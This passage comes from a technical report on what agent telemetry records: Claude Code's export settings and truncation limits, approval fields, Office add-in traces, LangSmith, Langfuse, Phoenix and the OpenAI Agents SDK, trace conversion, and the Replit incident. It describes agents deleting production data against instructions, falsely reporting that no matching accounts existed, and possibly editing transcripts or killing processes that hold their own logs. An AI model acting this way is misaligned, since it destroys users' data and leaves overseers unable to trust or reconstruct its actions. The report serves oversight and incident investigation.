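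The timeout is missing too. Claude Code's documentation describes automatic retries for model requests but not for tool calls, so the retry would probably happen inside the tool server, where a recorder in the harness can't detect it. Claude Code would then receive one result, "0 rows", and record one successful call.

### The switches

Each setting is an environment variable. The table follows the order in which an administrator would turn them on.

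| Setting | Default | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` | Off | Permits export, but sends nothing until a destination is set |
| `OTEL_METRICS_EXPORTER`, `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` | Not set | Metrics and events |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_ENHANCED_TELEMETRY_BETA` with `OTEL_TRACES_EXPORTER` | Off | Spans |
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Off | Text of the user's prompts |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | Same as the prompt setting | Text of the model's replies |
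| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Off | Shell commands, file paths and other arguments, real tool names, full error messages, commit identifiers |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Off | File contents, command output and results from web and external tools, on spans only |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Off | Complete model requests and responses, apart from thinking |
| `ENABLE_BETA_TRACING_DETAILED` with `BETA_TRACING_ENDPOINT` | Off | Spans for hooks, and, with further switches, the system prompt and new messages |

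The last pair is for debugging. Anthropic warns against using it in production because of the volume of data, and an organisation needs Anthropic's approval to use it in interactive sessions.

Claude Code's content switches suit investigations better than the single content setting in OpenTelemetry's Python utilities, which can't separate tool arguments from prompts. A company that doesn't want to store its developers' conversations can leave `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` off and still record every shell command through `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is probably the most valuable switch for a team whose agents can reach production systems. However, commands can contain passwords or customer data, and Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* advises leaving the content switches off unless the organisation has approved its telemetry system to hold such data.

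Some combinations of settings are easy to get wrong. Turning on the recording of prompts also records replies unless the administrator sets the reply switch to 0. Recording tool content requires tracing, so a team that exports only events will get the arguments of each call but not its output. Anthropic's example for feeding a security monitoring system exports events with full tool detail but no traces, so an investigator using it could read the command that the agent ran and learn how many bytes came back, but could not read the output itself.

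A gap in the data can also mean that a developer or a repository turned export off. A repository can do this by setting a signal's exporter to `none` in the project's settings files. Claude Code ignores other export settings in those files, so a downloaded repository can't start sending telemetry to a stranger. Organisations can stop both developers and repositories from turning export off by fixing the exporter choice in managed settings, which administrators control centrally. Fixing only the collector's address is not enough, because export can still be turned off.

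If an organisation has exported no telemetry, an investigator may still have the transcript that Claude Code saves for each session under `~/.claude/projects` on the machine where it runs. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. It does this in the background of a later session, so old transcripts stay on the machine until someone starts Claude Code again. An investigator should therefore copy the files before opening it. The transcript's format is internal and changes between versions, and an agent with shell access might be able to edit the file.

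### What the limits cut

With `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` on, the `tool_result` event includes the call's arguments. Claude Code truncates any single value longer than 512 characters and limits the whole input to about 4,000. The DELETE statement in the staging run is well under 100 characters, so it would be recorded in full. But if the agent had deleted 200 accounts by listing their five-digit identifiers, the event would include only about the first 80.

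Shell commands are not truncated, because the Bash tool has a separate field, `full_command`, that records them in full. So if the agent sends a long query through a command-line database client, the log contains all of it, but if it sends the same query through an external tool server, the log contains only the beginning.

Agents often write a script and then run it, in which case `full_command` may contain only something like `python cleanup.py`. The script itself was an argument to the earlier Write call, where it was subject to the 512-character limit. To capture the script, a team needs to turn on tracing, tool details and tool content. The Write call's span can then include a `tool.output` event with up to 60 KB per attribute.

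Claude Code limits most long content, including model replies, tool output and raw request bodies, to 60 KB by default. Anthropic chose this limit because many storage systems reject values above 64 KB. Administrators can raise it. When Claude Code shortens an output, it adds the original length, so readers can tell that something is missing.

Raw request bodies can quickly exceed the 60 KB limit, which is about 15,000 tokens at four characters per token. A conversation that grows by 2,000 tokens with each model call would exceed it by the eighth call, or sooner once the system prompt and tool definitions are included. Every later request in the log would be incomplete, including those closest to an accident near the end of a long run. If `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` is set to `file:` followed by a directory, Claude Code instead writes complete bodies to disk and puts only their paths in the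 events. These files are the best record Claude Code can produce of what the model received, but they start out on the agent's machine, so something else has to move them somewhere safe quickly.

Claude Code writes the `tool.output` event only when a tool returns successfully, so a failed call produces none. If a shell command stops partway with a permission error and tool details are on, the log includes the command in `full_command` and the error message in `tool_result`. Any output not in that message is missing from the telemetry unless the harness passed it to the model and raw bodies were on, in which case it should appear in the next request.

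Some successful tool calls also produce no output event. These include reading an image or a PDF, re-reading an unchanged file, and running a web search that Claude Code moves to the background, even after the search result arrives. Before version 2.1.283, web tools and external tool servers produced no output events at all, so the absence of these events in older traces doesn't mean that the tools returned nothing.

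No setting records the model's thinking, the reasoning it generates before it answers. Claude Code leaves thinking and tool requests out of the `assistant_response` event, and it always removes thinking from raw request and response bodies. The telemetry can show that the model asked to delete rows in `app-db-2` and what it told the user before and after, but it would not include a sentence from the model's thinking such as "app-db-2 must be the staging copy".

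Compaction also removes context. When Claude Code summarises a long conversation, the compaction event records the token counts before and after but not the summary. If the summary left out the word "production" from the original messages, only captured request bodies would show the omission.

### Silent failures and lost data

If the collector is unreachable or rejects the data, Claude Code runs normally and drops the records without raising an error in the application that started it. This is reasonable for a coding tool, because few developers would accept one that stops whenever a logging server goes down, but a team may not discover a broken exporter until it needs the data. Since version 2.1.179, developers using the SDK can set `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR=1` to receive export errors, and the debug log also contains them. One common cause of failed exports is an expired credential.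 An organisation can supply a script that generates fresh login headers, but if the script fails, the collector receives nothing from the session until the script works again.

Buffering loses less data, but often the most important part. Claude Code sends events and spans every five seconds and metrics every sixty. On a normal exit, it tries to send the rest within a short time limit. If something kills the process, the buffered data is lost. An agent that fills the machine's memory or terminates the wrong process can destroy the record of its own last few seconds.

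Claude Code writes `tool_decision` before a tool runs and `tool_result` afterwards. OpenTelemetry exporters normally send a span only once it has ended. So if the process dies 20 seconds into a shell command, the collector should have the decision, with the full command if tool details were on, but no result and no tool span. A decision without a result is a sign that a call was under way when recording stopped. For a call to an external tool server, the decision event includes the server and tool names but not the arguments, so the query would be lost unless the model's response had been saved.

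Claude Code gives each event a sequence number, counting from 0 when the process starts. If a user closes a session and resumes it later, the session identifier stays the same, but the new process starts counting from 0 again. Two events in one session can then have the same number, and a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Sorting by sequence number alone could therefore place an approval after the command it allowed. Anthropic recommends sorting by timestamp and using the sequence number only to order events with the same timestamp.

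An empty log could therefore mean that no agent ran, that the export failed or that a project file turned telemetry off. Claude Code sends a metric at the start of every session and an event for every prompt, so a team can check that both arrive before relying on the system. The team could also compare this data with model usage on the provider's bill to find machines that use tokens but send no events.

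### What allowed each call

Claude Code's telemetry is strongest at recording approvals, for which the OpenTelemetry span definitions have no standard attribute. Every `tool_decision` event records the source of the decision. `user_temporary` means that a person chose "Yes" at a prompt, `user_permanent` that they also asked not to be prompted again, `user_reject` that they refused, and `user_abort` that they dismissed the prompt without answering. `hook` means that the organisation's own code decided, and `config` mainly covers automatic decisions.

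The `config` value can refer to a rule in the project, a rule in the user's personal settings, a company policy, a command-line option, the built-in judgement that a tool is safe, or approval that the user gave earlier in the same interactive session. Anthropic says the value doesn't indicate which of these applied. If a user allows all file edits at 10:00 and the agent ruins a file at 10:40, the 10:40 event has the value `config`, and an investigator has to find the 10:00 event to learn that a person was involved.

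Two attributes added in version 2.1.301 narrow this down. The first records the permission mode in force when Claude Code checked the call. If the mode was `bypassPermissions`, probably nobody reviewed the command. The second applies to auto mode, in which a classifier model, rather than the user, judges whether a call is safe. This attribute records whether the classifier allowed the call, blocked it, gave no usable verdict or could not be reached. Claude Code also refuses the call in the last two cases, so a refusal doesn't always mean that the classifier judged the call unsafe.

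In versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311, a `safety_event` record could include the kind of rule behind a decision and the settings file the rule came from. Anthropic removed the event in version 2.1.312, and no setting restores it. Current versions can show that a rule stopped or allowed a call without showing whose rule it was.

The values `user_permanent` and `user_temporary` have a different meaning in sessions that run through the SDK or without an interactive user, where they appear both for the original choice and for later calls that match it. A `user_temporary` event from one of these sessions therefore doesn't prove that somebody looked at that particular command. Also, no event records what the approval prompt displayed, so in the staging run the telemetry would show that a person clicked "Yes" but not whether the prompt named the database.

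Hooks can also rewrite a tool's arguments before the tool runs, in which case the arguments in `tool_decision` may differ from those in `tool_result`. At least for shell commands, an investigator can compare the two to distinguish the call the model generated from the one the harness executed.

### Identity

The identity fields on each event describe the credential that Claude Code uses to call Anthropic. When a developer signs in and works at their own terminal, the fields include the developer's email address and account, which is what an investigator wants. When a company builds a customer service agent on the SDK, the fields describe the company's credential, whichever customer made the request. With a plain API key, or through Amazon Bedrock and similar services, the only identity fields are an identifier for the installation and one for the session.

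Developers can identify the end user by attaching a custom attribute to each SDK call. If a value contains an unencoded space ("Ana Silva" instead of "Ana%20Silva"), Claude Code omits all the custom attributes from events, including the one meant to identify the user, and reports no error.

None of these fields identifies the credential the agent used on the target system. In the staging run, the fields could show which developer started the session but not which database account had permission to delete production rows.

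### Links to other records

Claude Code records several identifiers that link its log to outside evidence. When the agent makes a git commit and tool details are on, the `tool_result` event includes the commit's identifier and branch. An investigator can trace a faulty line of code to the commit that introduced it, then use the commit's identifier to find the session, prompt and approval in the log.

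Each model request has an identifier from Anthropic's server and usually another that Claude Code generates. The second exists even if the connection fails before the server replies, so the request can still be searched for on both the client and the server. Since version 2.1.310, tool events also include the identifier of the response that requested the call. Without it, matching an action to a particular model output is hard when several subagents are working at once.

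When tracing is on, Claude Code sets a `TRACEPARENT` environment variable for every shell command it runs. The variable contains the identifiers of the current tool execution, so a script that reads it can attach its own spans to the agent's trace. Claude Code sends the same information in a header with requests to Anthropic's API and to tool servers over HTTP. It doesn't pass its export settings to these commands, so a script that produces spans needs its own collector address.

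By default, Claude Code stops sending trace context headers when an organisation routes model traffic through its own proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. It also stops setting the trace context variable for shell commands, so local scripts are no longer linked to the trace. An administrator can restore both by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`, but a database that ignores trace context will still be missing from the trace.

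### The Office agents' audit trail

Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook use a separate schema, and its defaults are nearly the reverse of Claude Code's. In the standard set-up, once an administrator gives the add-in a collector address, the telemetry includes prompts, tool inputs, tool outputs and document addresses by default, but not the text of the model's replies. A customer's record of the staging run would therefore lack the agent's false report that no matching accounts existed. Administrators who deliver the settings through a managed document, as Claude for Government does, choose the categories of content individually and can include replies.

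Each user turn produces an `agent.query` span that contains the prompt. The spans beneath it are `agent.stream` for model calls and `agent.tool_execution` for tools. According to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*, published in an earlier form in August 2026, the tool spans for Excel also count the cells that the agent read, wrote and copied. Agent traces rarely include the size of a change. The Excel add-in can record it because it runs inside the application it edits, whereas Claude Code's recorder has no comparable access to a remote database.

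The add-in cuts each long attribute at 4,000 characters by default, and administrators can set the limit anywhere from 256 to 32,000. By default, it records more than Claude Code does, but even its highest limit is about half of Claude Code's standard 60 KB. Much of the agent's work in Office goes through `execute_office_js`, which runs a script written by the model, so cutting a long script would remove part of the action from the record.

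An auditor could easily misread the approval field, `tool.accept_decision`. In August, Anthropic defined the value `manual` as meaning that the user had approved the action, and `deferred` as meaning that the action was waiting for review. But according to the December documentation, the add-in sets the field when the tool starts, and the value reflects only whether the add-in required approval at that moment. It doesn't record whether the user saw a request or how they answered.

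Under the December definition, a `manual` call may be one that the user declined, in which case a separate error field records the refusal. A `deferred` script may have changed the document without asking anyone, or may have stopped halfway to ask. With `auto_accept`, a user can decline a change to a setting during the run, but the span is still marked as successful and the refusal appears only in the tool's output. Anyone who counted `manual` values in August to measure human approval would have counted refusals as approvals.

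Anthropic has also corrected other parts of the description. It promised a complete transcript in its August help article, *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents*, but its December documentation promises only an ordered record of prompts and of the tool calls that have spans. Anthropic now says that clarifying questions and the user's answers are missing, along with the replies. In the help article, it also suggested using the session identifier to match activity to a company's login records when users don't sign in with a Claude account. According to the December documentation, this can't work with the logs of the model provider, gateway or identity provider, because the add-in never sends them that identifier. Investigators have to match individual model requests instead, which works only if the gateway logged the response identifiers and can identify its users.

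The add-in's richer default exposes more private data. It records a tool's input when the tool starts, so in Outlook the collector can receive the text of an email that the user decided not to send. It can also receive the names and messages of people outside the company who have never used the agent. Claude Code's defaults avoid this, but the log then lacks the detail needed to tell a harmless query from a destructive one.

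The Office add-in can also fail to send telemetry without showing the user a message. If an administrator enters a collector address that the add-in rejects as invalid, such as one containing a password, the add-in sends no traces or logs to anyone. The only sign on the machine is a warning in the browser's developer console.

### Trace export from the Claude Platform

Claude Code and the Office add-ins both record telemetry on the customer's side. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to the Claude Platform, its service for developers, in October 2026. The feature is in public beta and covers the Messages API (the basic interface for calling a Claude model), the Claude SDKs and Managed Agents (a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent's sessions).

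Managed Agents kept records before the new export was added. Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング*, a Japanese-language page on session tracing from April 2026, describes a timeline in the company's web console showing each event's content, time and token usage, and the result of each tool call. Developers could also download the raw events through the API. The new export lets them send traces to the system that holds the rest of their telemetry, where they can search records from the agent and the services around it together.

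How much this adds depends on who runs the tools. For a hosted agent, Anthropic's service has a record of both the model calls and the tool calls, and the customer has no harness of its own where it could add a recorder. An application that uses the Messages API and runs its own tools still needs its own instrumentation to record their execution, since Anthropic receives only the results the application sends back.

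When Claude Code calls Anthropic's API directly with tracing on, it sends its trace context with each request and stores the server's trace identifier as a link on its own span. An investigator can then go from a tool call on a developer's laptop to the server-side trace of the model request behind it, if both traces were kept.

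## LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix and the OpenAI Agents SDK

Many teams record their agents with tools made for debugging and evaluation. LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix are platforms that store and display traces, and the OpenAI Agents SDK is an agent-building library with built-in tracing. All four record prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results by default, so their records are much more useful after an accident than a default OpenTelemetry trace or Claude Code's default export. However, a software update can remove content from the record without causing an error, and converting a trace to another format can lose information.

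### The four data models

LangSmith calls each step a "run", which corresponds to an OpenTelemetry span, not a whole agent run. LangChain, the company that makes LangSmith, documents about 40 fields for each step. Its LangChain Python library requires an identifier, a name, a type (such as `llm`, `tool` or `chain`), a start time and the inputs. The outputs and end time can be empty, and the status can be `pending`. Unlike most OpenTelemetry traces, a LangSmith trace can therefore include a tool call that was unfinished when the process died, if the library had already sent the record.

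The `dotted_order` field gives each step's position in the tree. It joins the start time and identifier of the root step to those of every step below it, down to the current one. With shortened identifiers, part of the staging run could look like this:

```
20261205T101500Z7f3a                                             agent run
20261205T101500Z7f3a.20261205T101502Zb21c                        model call 1
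20261205T101500Z7f3a.20261205T101509Z90de                        tool: run_sql
20261205T101500Z7f3a.20261205T101509Z90de.20261205T101540Z44f8   DELETE (repeat)
```

Sorting these strings alphabetically puts every step after its parent and orders steps with the same parent by start time. If the `run_sql` record went missing, the string for the repeated DELETE would still contain the identifiers of `run_sql` and the root, whereas an OpenTelemetry span carries only the identifier of its immediate parent. The order depends on clocks, so steps that ran on different machines can appear in the wrong order.

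Two LangSmith field names are easy to misread. `session_id` identifies an experiment or the environment the agent belongs to, not a conversation with a user. `price_model_id` identifies the pricing model used to calculate the cost, not the language model.

Langfuse records each step as an observation. Its *Core Concepts* page describes a trace as the group of observations that share a trace identifier, and a session as an optional group of traces from the same user interaction, such as a chat thread. Every observation carries a copy of the trace's attributes, including the user and the session, so an investigator can search directly for every tool call made for one user. The application supplies the user identifier, which shows whose request the agent was handling but not which credential a tool used.

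Langfuse also has an environment attribute that describes where the application is deployed, with values such as `production` and `staging`. If an agent deployed in staging deleted rows from a production database, every observation would still have the environment `staging`.

Langfuse's *Observation Types* lists ten types: event, span, generation (a model call), agent, tool, chain, retriever, evaluator, embedding and guardrail. A retriever only looks something up, whereas a tool can change something, so filtering by type can remove many harmless steps from a long trace. But the developer or the agent framework integration sets the type, and Langfuse doesn't verify it. If a developer labelled a general SQL function as a retriever, filtering out retrievers would also hide any DELETE statements it ran.

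Phoenix, made by Arize, uses a set of OpenTelemetry attributes called OpenInference. Arize describes OpenInference and the `gen_ai` conventions as two overlapping standards. OpenInference has twelve span kinds, including `LLM`, `TOOL`, `AGENT`, `RETRIEVER` and `PROMPT`. According to its *Required and Recommended Attributes*, the kind is the only attribute that every span must have, so a span with no content is still valid. The input and output are "highly recommended", partly because they make evaluation possible.

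OpenInference gives each part of each message its own numbered attribute, such as `llm.input_messages.0.message.role`, whereas the current `gen_ai` conventions put the whole chat history in one structured attribute. If each message has a role and some text, 64 messages produce 128 attributes, which is OpenTelemetry's default limit for one span. A long conversation can therefore lose messages unless the tracing set-up raises the limit.

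The OpenAI Agents SDK has separate span types for agents, model generations, function calls, guardrails and handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. Tracing is on by default. Generation and function spans store their inputs and outputs. A response span mainly holds the identifier of a model response, so a copy of the trace may contain that identifier but not the response text. An agent span lists the agent's name, tools, possible handoffs and output type, but has no field for its instructions or version.

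Developers can add custom spans for anything else. One of OpenAI's examples wraps a database query and records the number of results. In the staging run, a custom span around each attempt inside `run_sql` would have captured the timeout.

| | LangSmith | Langfuse | Phoenix (OpenInference) | OpenAI Agents SDK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic record | Run | Observation | OpenTelemetry span | Span |
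| Record types | `llm`, `tool`, `chain`, `retriever` and others | Ten, including generation, tool and guardrail | Twelve, including `LLM`, `TOOL` and `AGENT` | Agent, generation, response, function, handoff, guardrail and others |
| Main fields | Identifier, name, type, start time and inputs, all required | Trace identifier, type, input, output | Span kind, the only required attribute | Depends on the type |
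| Content by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a response span may hold only an identifier |
| Keeping content out | Settings that hide inputs and outputs | A masking function that the developer supplies | Settings that hide inputs and outputs | `trace_include_sensitive_data` |
| Sampling | A rate set in the library | A rate set in the library | OpenTelemetry samplers | Tracing on or off for each run |
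| Application or prompt version | No dedicated field; tags or `extra` can hold it | Release and version attributes | `PROMPT` spans record how a template was filled in | No field on the agent span |

The last row matters because none of these tools can link a run to a prompt version unless the application supplies one. Langfuse has a standard place to record the version, but someone has to update it whenever the prompt changes, as with OpenTelemetry's agent version. If the full content is captured, an investigator can partly make up for a missing or outdated version by comparing the system prompts themselves.

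Model names have a similar weakness. In Langfuse's sample code, the developer sets the model to `gpt-4` before making the call, so the field records the name of the requested model and not the exact version that generated the response.

The switch in the OpenAI SDK covers model calls and function calls together, so a team can't use it to keep tool arguments while leaving out prompts. The user panilya reported in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools* that, with the switch off, inputs and outputs still appeared in traces when one agent called another as a tool. A team that depends on masking should therefore test it with each kind of call its agents make.

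### Why these tools capture content

The main uses of these tools require the text of inputs and outputs. A developer can't tell from timings and token counts why an agent gave a wrong answer, an automatic evaluator can't grade an answer it doesn't have, and a team needs the original input to turn a failed run into a test. LangSmith has fields that support evaluation and testing. One links a step to an example in a test set, another indicates whether the step is part of a dataset, and a third summarises feedback scores.

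A team that sets up LangSmith has usually decided to send its agent's data there. An OpenTelemetry library may instead send the data to a telemetry system that the company built years earlier for response times and errors, with no plan for storing customers' messages.

Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, a package that produces OpenTelemetry spans for the OpenAI Agents SDK, records prompts and completions by default to make debugging and evaluation easier. The OpenTelemetry conventions recommend the opposite default. Because the default depends on the library, an investigator can't tell from the OpenTelemetry format alone whether to expect content in a trace.

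Retrieved documents, like resent conversations, add to storage costs when content is captured. The same document appears in the retriever's output and in the model calls that follow, and it may appear again in the inputs and outputs of the surrounding agent or chain. LangSmith has fields for the addresses of inputs and outputs in separate file storage, which keeps the main records small.

Audio takes far more space. The OpenAI SDK's voice spans include uncompressed input and output audio by default, encoded as text. At 24,000 16-bit samples per second, each minute of audio takes about 3.8 MB. A separate setting excludes the audio from the spans.

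Recording large content can also crash the agent, which would be worse than an incomplete trace. Google's *TelemetryConfig*, a reference page for the Agent Development Kit (ADK), cites the risks of leaking personal data and running out of memory as reasons for leaving prompts and payloads out by default.

If a customer asks a company to delete their data, the company has to find every copy, including those in traces. Langfuse's user attribute helps find the customer's own traces, but not their details in another customer's trace. LangSmith has a token for sharing access to a step's data, and anyone who receives it may be able to read the prompt without an account on the company's own systems. Organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement can't use OpenAI's tracing, so they need another way to record runs.

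*Data Privacy*, from the error-monitoring company Sentry, describes an SDK that collects content by default but lets developers turn off inputs and outputs independently.

### Upgrades that change what a library records

An improvement to a trace format can remove the content of model calls, as happened in the Go version of Google's ADK. Version 0.4.0 stored the full model request and response on each span, in two attributes specific to Google. Version 0.5.0 switched to the `gen_ai` conventions and recorded only the operation, the requested model, the stop reason and two token counts.

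The user peterkarabinovic reported the problem in issue 608 of the project's repository, *GenerateContent spans missing opt-in support for capturing instructions, inputs, and outputs*. Their team had written code that sent the conversation from each span to the team's own monitoring system. After the upgrade, the spans still arrived but no longer contained the conversation. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, libraries should offer a way to turn on content capture, but version 0.5.0 had none.

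Google's *Releases* would not have given the team much warning, because the notes for version 0.5.0 mention the new OpenTelemetry tracing and the removal of the old model-call spans, but not the loss of messages. An alert for missing traces wouldn't have helped either, because traces were still being recorded.

Google has since fixed most of the problem. Version 0.6.0 added structured logging through OpenTelemetry, which Google had begun before the issue appeared. Google's *Agent activity logging* now documents a setting that captures content in Go, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. Setting it to `true` puts the text on log events, so code that reads only spans, like peterkarabinovic's, needs one of the values that put content on spans. Runs that a team recorded after upgrading but before changing the setting still lack content.

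An investigator who finds an ADK trace without content should also check the application's ordinary text log. In the Python version, this log records the name and arguments of each tool that runs at the default log level, even though the OpenTelemetry records omit prompts. The log could therefore preserve the DELETE from the staging run. Turning off content in the telemetry doesn't keep sensitive arguments out of every log.

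An SDK upgrade can turn content capture on as well as off. Before version 3.0 of its Python SDK, Sentry treated model and tool content as personal data and left it out unless the developer opted in. Current versions collect it by default, so a team that upgrades without changing its settings could start sending customers' messages to an outside company.

A masking setting can break the trace. In January 2026, DineshThumma9 (2026) proposed a fix for a fault in the Python version of ADK. When a team turned content capture off, the library replaced the missing content with an empty Python dictionary, which OpenTelemetry doesn't accept as an attribute value. One user who had turned capture off on Google's hosting service found that the traces did not appear in the trace viewer.

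### New interfaces that no recorder covers

A recorder that wraps a model provider's client library covers only the functions its developers know about. For example, Anthropic launched its Managed Agents service in public beta on 8 April 2026. According to issue 259 in the Python repository of Braintrust, an evaluation and tracing platform, calls to the service produced no traces.

Braintrust's library replaces the Anthropic client with a wrapper that has its own version of `messages`, the interface for ordinary model calls. When an application uses an interface the wrapper doesn't define, such as `sessions`, Python returns the original client's version. The call works, but Braintrust doesn't record it. This lets applications use new Anthropic features before Braintrust supports them, but it would be safer if the wrapper also logged a warning whenever an application used an interface it couldn't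 record.

A single missing session could contain hundreds of actions, because a managed agent can run shell commands, edit files and search the web on Anthropic's servers. A company that used both interfaces would still receive traces of its ordinary model calls, so its dashboard would look normal.

It isn't clear when Braintrust fixed the Python library. According to the original issue, Braintrust's documentation did not mention managed agents. By June, the documentation listed them as supported, according to a second issue, this one about Braintrust's JavaScript library. This suggests that the Python library had gained support in between, but the JavaScript library still recorded nothing, and a search of its source code for the names of the new interfaces returned no matches. A JavaScript team relying on the documentation would have wrongly believed that it had traces.

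LangSmith only partly supports the same service. LangChain's *Trace Claude Managed Agents* states that tracing works only in TypeScript and covers only the events of the top-level session. Subagents send their events through a separate stream that LangSmith does not yet read. If a subagent deleted the wrong files, the trace could show the main agent delegating the task and receiving a report, but not the command that deleted the files. Anthropic's own trace export does not depend on a third party's wrapper.

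Like Claude Code, Langfuse's library sends records in batches, but a short program can lose the unsent ones even on a normal exit unless the developer calls `flush()` first. This can happen in scheduled jobs, such as a nightly clean-up of test accounts. It rarely happens on a web server that runs for weeks, so code that records correctly on a server may record nothing when a team reuses it in a script.

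An automated test could catch most of these failures. After each upgrade, it would run a short task that includes a subagent and a tool call through every interface the company uses, then check that a known phrase appears in the stored trace. A test that checked only whether a trace exists would have missed the loss of content in ADK.

### What conversion loses

Companies often need to move traces between tools, for example when they change vendor or when an investigator wants to combine records from several teams. Some information is lost in the move because tools use the same field name for different things. If a converter copies LangSmith's `session_id` into Langfuse's session, thousands of unrelated conversations from one environment will appear as a single session.

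Other information has no counterpart in the new format. The OpenAI SDK has a span type for handoffs, but Langfuse's ten types and OpenInference's twelve kinds don't include one. A converter has to turn a handoff into a general span and may keep the two agents' names only as free text. An investigator could still read that one agent passed control to another, but could no longer find the handoff by searching by type.

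A converted record can also contain references that later break. A converted LangSmith record may contain the address of the inputs in file storage, and a converted OpenAI record may contain only a response identifier. If the original vendor deletes the text before anyone copies it, the new record will refer to text that no longer exists.

Two traces that follow the OpenTelemetry conventions can still store their messages in different places. Depending on the library and its age, the text may be on the span, in separate log records or in the older events attached to spans. agentevals, a tool that evaluates agents from their traces, copies messages from the older events onto the span so that the rest of its code can read them in one form. If the text is in log records and a team exports only the spans, the exported trace lacks that text and looks the same as one recorded with content capture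 turned off.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for labeling the individual steps of agent runs. The tool reads six formats, including OpenTelemetry's, LangSmith's and Langfuse's, and converts each run into an ordered list of steps, each with an actor, a kind, a nesting depth and a set of named fields. It identifies each format by a marker that no other format uses, such as `run_type` together with `dotted_order` for LangSmith.

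Annotrace keeps each format's own names for the kinds of step, such as `execute_tool` from OpenTelemetry and `tool` from Langfuse. This avoids forcing different concepts into one category, but anyone searching for all tool calls has to list several kinds. Annotrace's published list for Langfuse contains only agent, generation, tool and span, and leaves out six of Langfuse's types, including retriever and guardrail. Losing the guardrail type would matter to an investigator, because it could show that a safety check ran before the action.

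The formats also differ in how much structure they record. OpenTelemetry, LangSmith and Langfuse traces are nested, so Annotrace can show which agent delegated a step. Plain chat messages and the format of Who&When, a research dataset of failed runs, don't record nesting, so a converter can't restore it. The nesting depth and order of steps are enough to rebuild a tree, but start and end times are needed to show whether two subagents worked at the same time.

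Conversion can sometimes recover structure. In one of the six formats, a coordinating agent sends questions to worker agents, and each worker's reasoning, searches and answers can sit in a single text field. Annotrace splits this field at its tags into separate cycles. In one example, the coordinator asked whether a person was an actor. The worker reasoned that the person was a software engineer but answered "yes". The run's final answer happened to be correct, so someone who labelled only the whole run would have called it a success.

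Huang and colleagues tested the splitting against an earlier set of 40 runs that people had divided by hand, and it reproduced all 235 units. This is good evidence that the splitting works for that format, but it doesn't measure what the OpenTelemetry, LangSmith and Langfuse adapters lose. In a smaller test of agreement, two models labelled the same six runs and agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%), with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for agreement by chance) of 0.82.

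Limits on access to a trace can matter as much as its format. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface that returns one session from Agentforce, its platform for business agents, as OpenTelemetry-formatted JSON. The result combines the turns, messages, model calls, actions, quality scores and user feedback, so an investigator doesn't have to join them by hand. But the company using Agentforce has to turn on data collection beforehand.

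The interface returns only sessions that started within the previous 72 hours. If an agent damages customer records on Thursday evening, an investigator who starts work on Monday morning can no longer export the session. A session that has been open for four days can't be exported either, even if the damage happened an hour ago. Someone with access to Salesforce's data platform can still query the underlying data for as long as the company keeps it, but they have to assemble the session themselves.

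Each request also covers only one session. To export everything from one hour, a company has to query for a list of sessions and then request them one at a time, within Salesforce's rate limits. A company that wants complete records outside Salesforce should therefore run the export on a schedule rather than wait for an incident.

The export also includes only what the person requesting it has permission to see. An investigator with restricted access may receive less of a session than an administrator would, so it makes sense to record whose account produced each file.

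The OpenTelemetry format fixes how to represent spans, times and identifiers, so other platforms can load Agentforce traces without transformation, as Salesforce says. But the format doesn't guarantee that those platforms can interpret the attributes. A dashboard that counts tool calls by `gen_ai.tool.name` will count Agentforce actions only if their spans use that attribute name. Otherwise, it will load the trace without an error and show zero tool calls.

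## Replit and Amazon Kiro: matching an agent's trace to the systems it changed

The best evidence of what an agent changed is in the database or cloud account it acted on, whatever format its trace uses. Two incidents from 2025 show why this evidence matters. The public argument about both rests mostly on statements by the people and companies involved, and in the Replit case also on the agent's own description of what happened.

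### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a browser-based agent that builds and hosts software from written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. On 18 July he wrote, in a post that The Stack reproduces, that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

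The most specific account is *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells database controls. At 4:26 a.m., Replit's agent saw empty query results, ran `npm run db:push` and dropped every table, despite an instruction in `replit.md` to make no more changes without explicit permission. In its own messages, the agent reported losing data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

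The day is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of an article from The Register, dates Day 7 of Lemkin's experiment to 17 July. The AI Incident Database's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), copied from Tom's Hardware, puts Lemkin's discovery of the loss on Day 9. By the first article's dating, that would be the day after he announced it. Someone searching a database log for 4:26 would have to check more than one morning, and probably more than one time zone.

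Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". In the same post, quoted by NDTV, he promised a refund and a postmortem. According to Tianzhou, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, so the agent could delete production data without selecting the wrong database. Masad said Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically.

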